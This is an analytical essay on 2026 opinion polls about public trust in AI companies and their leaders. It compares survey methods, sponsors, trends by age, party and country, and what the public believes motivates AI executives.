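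In this example, 249 people count as trusting Amodei and 751 as not trusting him, or 25% and 75%, which is almost the same as CNBC's figures. But more than four-fifths of the 751 have nothing against him, and two-thirds of those couldn't say who he is.

The same calculation changes the order of the leaders. The figures for the other two come from Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

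| | Amodei | Altman | Musk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not familiar | 50% | 31% | 2% |
| Neither | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Favorable | 12% | 18% | 34% |
| Unfavorable | 13% | 28% | 47% |
| Unfavorable, among people with a view | 52% | 61% | 58% |
| "Don't trust" in the example | 75% | 73% | 63% |
| "Don't trust" in CNBC's poll | about 75% | 69% | 70% |

In the example, Amodei ranks as the least trusted of the three even though he has the fewest critics. Musk has more than three times as many critics but ranks highest, because almost everyone already has an opinion of him.

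The one-in-six rate is a guess, because nobody has measured how often people trust a stranger in this kind of poll. It fits the result for Amodei better than the result for Musk. Young adults in CNBC's poll trusted Musk less than the example predicts, probably because they like him less than older people do, and liking a person is also different from trusting him with AI.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the distrust, though. Nearly everyone knows Musk and Zuckerberg, and about 70% of young adults distrusted both. The answers about Amodei may also reflect opinion of the industry, since a public that thought well of it might have given an unknown AI executive the benefit of the doubt.

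Surveys of older Americans point in a similar direction, but less dramatically. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust AI companies' leaders to decide in society's best interests. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 12% of adults agreed that the leaders of American AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them. At least 60% agreed with neither statement, so an accurate headline could emphasize either the 88% who didn't call AI leaders trustworthy or the 72% who didn't call them untrustworthy.

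Even the share of people who know of Altman depends on how pollsters measure it. In May 2026, 46% of people had heard of him (YouGov), but only 31% of Verasight's respondents said they weren't familiar with him. Some respondents probably give opinions of people whose names they only vaguely recognize.

### Who answered, and who paid

Several of these surveys used online panels. Some panels recruit people at random, usually by post, while others let anyone sign up. Roser left surveys from panels that anyone can join out of his comparison because their results can be badly wrong. In one such survey, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

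Anthropic's survey drew on YouGov's online panel, and even its very large sample can't correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. The margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only random sampling error. YouGov corrected for age, sex, education, race and state, but panel members may still be more comfortable with computers than the general public. If so, the true level of trust in AI companies could be lower than 15%, because Anthropic found that people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted the companies more.

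Anthropic sponsored the survey and had no obvious reason to want its own industry ranked as the least trusted institution on the list, which makes that finding more believable. I would be more careful with the survey's finding that 71% want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, because that result suits a company that campaigns for regulation. But other pollsters get similar answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

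Other sponsors had clearer interests. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a lobby for smaller technology companies, paid YouGov to survey about 1,200 adults. Seventy-one percent said that big technology companies had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The association's founders include Yelp and Proton, which have both long complained about Google. Navigator Research, which advises progressive politicians on their message, found that voters in closely contested congressional districts dislike AI companies and leaders and think they have too much influence on lawmakers (Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026)). Neither result is surprising enough to suggest manipulation, but a sponsor can choose what to ask and which answers to publish.

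### Has trust fallen?

Trust in companies has fallen unevenly over the past year but is not at a record low. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026. Morning Consult's measure of net trust (trust minus distrust), averaged over ten AI brands, rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

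Most of the ten brands scored lower in April 2026 than in April 2025. xAI fell by 5.5 points, Meta AI by 5 and OpenAI by 2.2. Anthropic gained 1.4 points, and Gemini gained 6, more than any other brand. Laughlin links the industry's decline to bad news in late 2025 about layoffs, chatbots and mental health, and deepfakes. The timing fits this explanation, but he doesn't test it.

Public opinion of AI itself has worsened since 2021. When Pew first asked that year whether people were more concerned or excited about AI, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in less than a year. The share who thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI changed much less, from 73% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac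 University, 2025) to 76% in March 2026.

One recent poll suggests that opinion of AI is recovering. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. A single month's change may be noise, and an Ipsos survey taken a few days later still found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

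Meanwhile, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Morning Consult. Companies that hoped people would come to trust AI by using it were only partly right, because use kept rising after October while trust fell.

### Age and party

Young adults have lost trust in the industry fastest. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% among people aged 18 to 29 in one year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that, in a separate survey by Gallup and two education funders, the share of Gen Z who said AI made them excited dropped from 36% to 22%.

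Millennials gave AI brands the best ratings of any generation in Morning Consult's data, so trust doesn't simply rise with age. Their ratings showed 17.7 points more trust than distrust, compared with 4.1 for Gen Z and 9.3 for boomers. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, millennials were also the generation most likely to say that AI's leaders didn't represent their interests, at 56%. They may resent the companies' owners even though they like the products. Among the oldest Americans, born before 1946, 76% said they didn't know enough to judge.

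CNBC's poll covered all of Gen Z's adults and many millennials, so its figures shouldn't stand for the country as a whole.

Differences between the parties were once small but have grown. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reported. Democrats' average trust in AI brands fell from more than 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The most likely reason is the change of government, since President Trump has embraced the industry. Anthropic, which clashed with his administration over military use of its models, had a gap of only one point between the parties.

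Even among Republicans, still the most trusting political group in Gallup's 2026 survey, only 35% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41%. That was the largest fall of any political group, so Gallup and Morning Consult disagree about which party has become more negative. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35% of Republicans felt unrepresented, compared with 54% of Democrats. The gap arose largely because more Republicans said they didn't know enough.

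### Compared with other industries and institutions

In August 2026 Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He argued that people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades, and that AI is only the latest case (Common Dreams (2026)).

The surveys partly support him. Americans do distrust other institutions. Bentley University reports that 74% don't trust the federal government to act in society's interest, up from 69% in 2025. But Americans seem to trust businesses less with AI than in general. In 2025, 43% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, while only 31% trusted them to use AI responsibly, according to Bentley.

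Morning Consult measures what share of the people who have heard of a brand distrust it. The average share for AI brands was the tenth highest among 198 industries.

| Industry | Average distrust |
| --- | --- |
| Tobacco | 32.2% |
| Chemicals | 29.2% |
| Sports betting | 27.8% |
| Crypto | 26.9% |
| Prescription medicines | 25.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 25.5% |
| Social media | 25.4% |

Hair-removal waxing and alcoholic seltzer also ranked above AI, so a high place on this list doesn't necessarily mean that people think an industry is dangerous. xAI stands out more, because 37% of the people who knew it distrusted it, the fifth-highest figure among 3,198 brands.

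Surveys differ on whether Americans trust AI companies less than the government. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, 20% trusted the federal government and 15% trusted the companies. In Morning Consult's, distrust exceeded trust by 28 points for the government, 18 for large technology companies, 14 for AI companies and 7 for banks.

Anthropic asked who should be trusted to make the decisions, whereas Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use the tool responsibly. Someone might reasonably think OpenAI understands its own chatbot better than a federal agency does and still not want OpenAI to write the rules. Trust also differed by income. Americans in households earning over $100,000 trusted AI companies by a net 11 points, while those in households earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22.

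### Britain, the European Union and Asia

Surveys in other countries mostly ask about products and the technology, and much less about the people in charge. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, found only low to middling trust in technology companies and governments to manage AI well.

Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. These are some of its scores, trust minus distrust, in the spring of 2026:

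| Country | Score | Country | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 72.5 | Japan | 21.0 |
| Vietnam | 59.6 | France | 19.9 |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | United States | 18.0 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | Britain | 11.2 |
| Spain | 35.8 | Sweden | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.8 | Netherlands | 10.0 |

In Laughlin's figures, Sweden and the Netherlands scored lower than Britain, and France, Germany and Japan were within four points of the United States. This doesn't really support his conclusion that distrust is "almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world". The sharper division is between these rich countries and most of Asia, Africa and South America. An older survey by the public relations firm Edelman found a similar division. People in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands rejected the growing use of AI by three to one, while in India, China and Thailand far more people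 accepted it than rejected it, Fudzilla (2024) reported.

Laughlin has stronger evidence about the direction of change. Among the 15 countries for which he gives a trend, trust in ChatGPT fell over the year only in the United States, Canada and Australia. It rose by 4.6 points in Britain, 4.5 in Germany and 9.9 in India.

Trust varies more with age in Europe than in the United States. In Britain, people aged 30 to 44 gave ChatGPT a score of 25.8, while those aged 65 and over gave it minus 6.5. Americans under 30 are unusual in being almost as distrustful as those 65 and over, with scores of 12.9 and 10.3 respectively.

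None of this shows that Indians or Koreans trust Altman. A high score for ChatGPT may only mean that people find it useful, and respondents in some countries tend to rate everything more generously. Online surveys in poorer countries also reach city dwellers and graduates more easily than other people, which probably raises ChatGPT's score.

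## What does the public think drives AI leaders, and why?

People who distrust AI leaders may think them reckless, out of their depth, or sincere but mistaken, rather than greedy. Pollsters often ask about trust but hardly ever about motives, and only two national surveys from 2026 seem to cover motives well enough to be useful.

### Surveys that ask about motives

CBS News (2026) published the more direct of the two. YouGov questioned 2,064 American adults on 13–15 May, in the last days of the *Musk v. Altman* trial. They said yes or no to whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use" for each of four purposes. These are the shares who said yes:

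| Purpose | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% | 68% | 68% |

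In the CBS poll, 78% said yes to power and 71% to scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% said yes to both. Many Americans therefore take a milder view than Aguirre, who told Axios the motive was power. But the poll didn't let respondents say which purpose mattered most, and its list left out money and rivalry. Nearly everyone picked yes or no, but Quinnipiac's March poll suggests that many people know too little about AI's leaders to judge them, so some of the CBS answers are probably guesses.

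The other survey, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), asked 1,690 adults about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent said the proposals were "primarily designed to benefit the companies" by favoring established players and blocking competition. Only 9% said they were primarily designed to protect the public, 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% weren't sure. Among people with an opinion, nearly two-thirds chose the first answer, which amounts to regulatory capture. Adults under 30 chose it most often, at 53%. However, that answer combined benefiting the companies with blocking competition, so someone who thought the companies only wanted good publicity had no better option. The survey also came three months before the leaders called for slower development.

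Nobody seems to have asked a representative national sample whether AI companies put profit before safety. California Insider reported that 90% of its readers believed "profit-driven AI companies" couldn't be relied on to put truth and safety ahead of growth. That figure is nearly worthless as a measure of public opinion, because readers chose whether to take part. If the statement they judged used those words, it was also worded in a way that assumed the companies were driven by profit.

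Questions about who should have power over AI have a similar weakness. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters conducted for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Few people would choose the billionaires, whatever they thought of the billionaires' motives. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave respondents a longer list of options, and AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists.

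There is much more evidence that people want AI to develop slowly. In October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In September, Quinnipiac University found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

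Someone can want slower development and still think the leaders mean well. The leaders had themselves asked for a slowdown by the time Quinnipiac published those results. Yet 74% of adults in the same poll had little or no trust in them, so agreeing with the public about speed had evidently not earned the leaders its trust.

People also seem to think about motives less than the CBS figures suggest. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions between 23 March and 3 April. Their most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. Most had little to say about particular companies, though some who had opinions mentioned whether a company put profit ahead of the public good.

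### Where the suspicion comes from

One explanation is that people learned what to expect from technology companies from their experience with social media. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch argued this in August, after Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto promising AI that would put "power in people's hands". Brandom cited a survey in which 64% of Americans thought social media had harmed democracy, and said the manifesto repeatedly showed how executives had lost the public's trust, according to Common Dreams (2026).

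Verasight's results by age don't fit the idea that social media is the main cause. If it were, the people who think worst of social media companies should also think worst of AI companies. Among people aged 65 and over, 59% said social media companies do more harm than good, the highest share of any age group, but only 33% said the same of AI companies, the lowest share. Comparing age groups is a crude test, and their opinions of AI companies differ by only a few points. Still, Americans as a whole judge AI companies less harshly, with 37% saying they do more harm than good, compared with 51% for social media companies and 75% for tobacco companies.

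Fear for jobs is a better explanation, partly because it includes a belief about motive. Most people in the CBS poll thought the companies wanted to replace workers. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who said AI's leaders did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The two changes may have separate causes, but the leaders have encouraged the fear. When Slingshot's respondents heard an AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% reacted with fear or firm opposition. A listener could reasonably wonder why anyone who believed the prediction would build the technology.

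Most people are less worried about their own jobs. In March, only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Their view of the companies may therefore depend more on what they expect to happen to other people than on any personal loss.

Data centers have made AI companies unpopular for more practical reasons. Quinnipiac University found that 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their community. When it gave opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A resident might object for all three reasons no matter who owned the data center. But the poll didn't offer dislike of the owners as a reason, so it doesn't show how many opponents also resented them.

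Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about AI companies' motives than about government policy on AI. In the CBS poll, Democrats were 8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI companies wanted more power, but 33 points more likely to say that government policy would not make sure people used AI appropriately. President Trump's support for the industry may have made Republicans more confident in the government's handling of AI, but three-quarters of them still think AI companies want more power.

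Some of this suspicion would apply to executives in any industry. CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 Americans want CEOs to "stop being greedy"* (2026) describes a poll about what people wished corporate leaders in general understood about economic life.

### Did the trial change public opinion?

The trial drew a great deal of news coverage, which may also have shaped opinions of the leaders. When Altman first testified, Axios described the central fight as being over whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to "put AI safety ahead of money and control". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) said the trial had shed light on the "flaws and outsize ambitions of the small number of billionaires" steering AI. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the case showed how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech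 figures and their personal rivalries".

Protesters outside the courthouse denounced both Musk and Altman. According to the Inquirer, their signs said the real losers were ordinary people, whose lives were being upended by an industry of out-of-touch billionaires who couldn't get along. The press framed the case in much the same way. Judge Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, which probably helped keep attention on the founders' characters. Some of Altman's text messages became memes and inspired parody songs, so the trial may have reached people who don't follow business news.

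After the verdict, Axios wrote that the trial had "cemented a growing public fear" about the leaders' motives. As evidence, it said that trust in AI was falling and that AI had lower approval than the war in Iran or the US immigration enforcement agency. Neither point is about the leaders' motives, and the article cited no polls from before and after the trial.

Axios was right that suspicion had been growing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac that AI's leaders did not represent their interests rose by ten points. The share who felt represented stayed at 5%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. But this change came before the trial opened in late April.

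There is much less evidence that the trial cemented public opinion. No published poll seems to have asked about motives both before and after it. The closest comparison is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference would be about 4.7 points, so the trial could have moved opinion slightly in either direction without the polls detecting it. People can also become more suspicious of a chief executive without changing their minds about whether AI is useful.

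In CNBC's August poll of young adults, Altman and Musk each did slightly better than Pichai and Amodei, who weren't parties to the case. If the trial had done lasting damage, Altman and Musk should have suffered most. The poll is weak evidence against such damage, because its forced choice counts against little-known executives such as Amodei. But many Americans didn't know Altman either that spring, so the trial can hardly have cemented their fears about him.

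The trial may have made people who already suspected the leaders more certain, as Axios implied. In September, 45% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all in AI companies' leaders, but Quinnipiac's March report has no comparable figure. Axios's claim is plausible, but so far it is a journalist's impression that the polls neither confirm nor refute.

### Public reactions to Anthropic's refusal

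If people think AI companies care only about money and power, a company that visibly gives up both might change their minds. The most public example came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Slingshot's interviews began less than a month later.

Both Democrats and Republicans praised the refusal, and some respondents thought the government's blacklisting of Anthropic reflected well on the company. A 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said, "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." In answers to a separate question about AI companies, several people also praised Anthropic's position on military and surveillance uses.

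These answers show that some people admired the decision, but they give little evidence of what people thought had motivated it. The interviewers described the refusal, the blacklisting and OpenAI's deal, then asked, "What do you think about AI being used in war?" Someone who opposes autonomous weapons would praise a company for refusing to supply them even if he thought the company only wanted publicity. Slingshot Strategies also didn't report how many people praised Anthropic. Most respondents knew too little about the companies to tell them apart, so the refusal can't have changed many opinions by then.

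A better test would be to describe the refusal to a random half of respondents and then ask all respondents what drives the company. This would cost little. In June, Verasight ran a similar experiment on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told half its respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the others only that it came from a senator. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

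Anthropic's later ratings are mixed. It did well in the 2026 Axios Harris reputation poll. But Harris had never included it before, according to The Washington Times (2026), so the ranking can't show whether the refusal helped. In Verasight's June survey, 30% of adults trusted the government more to determine whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to say. People may admire Anthropic for turning down a contract and still not want it to judge its own products.

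### How companies respond to distrust

Distrust hasn't stopped people from using chatbots, so its main danger for AI companies is political. Verasight found that 89% of adults wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Support for the stock transfer shows that many people would go much further than safety rules.

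Politicians already use these polls. In his Wall Street Journal opinion article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cited Quinnipiac's finding that only 5% think AI's leaders represent their interests, and urged Congress to act. The number is accurate, but it doesn't show how many people had no opinion. Politicians also have reason to think voters won't punish them for doing nothing, because AI came last among the 13 issues in the poll Gold reported.

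*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and then move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected a shutdown to be hard, because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download many capable models.

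OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of scenarios and that "these scenarios are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Planning for emergencies is normal, and a company that expected a disaster and made no plans would deserve more criticism. But Curi reports that the planning is mainly a race to educate members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. That could produce better laws than legislators would write in a panic, but it could also give the companies more influence when the public trusts them least.

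Companies have also asked for regulation for reasons other than public distrust. In June 2026, executives who had backed Trump's promise to leave AI alone wanted a formal framework, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). They were reacting to export controls on Anthropic and the government's management of an OpenAI launch, which they considered worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A company could want predictable rules for that reason even if the public trusted it.

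Violence is a separate danger for the leaders. The attacks on Altman's home in April 2026, the month the trial opened, are weak evidence of public opinion, because very few people who tell a survey they distrust an executive would hurt him. But such attacks could make executives appear in public less often, and the public already knows little about most of them.

Companies have also tried persuasion. In his manifesto, Zuckerberg rejected the view of some AI developers that the technology would "eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance". Amodei called the problem a crisis of trust the same month. He didn't believe that any publicity campaign could solve it, but said that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might, Common Dreams reported. His company had paid for Super Bowl commercials six months earlier, though they promoted a product more than the industry.

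A cure for cancer might not change what people think of the companies' motives. Most Americans in the CBS poll already believed that the companies were pursuing medical advances, and most of them thought the companies wanted power as well.

Companies could more easily publish what they do about the risks people care about most. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* (2026) asked 2,012 adults to rank their priorities for companies' use of AI. The top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Of 110 large companies, including six of the biggest cloud providers, only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation in their published AI principles, and only 27 mentioned human oversight.
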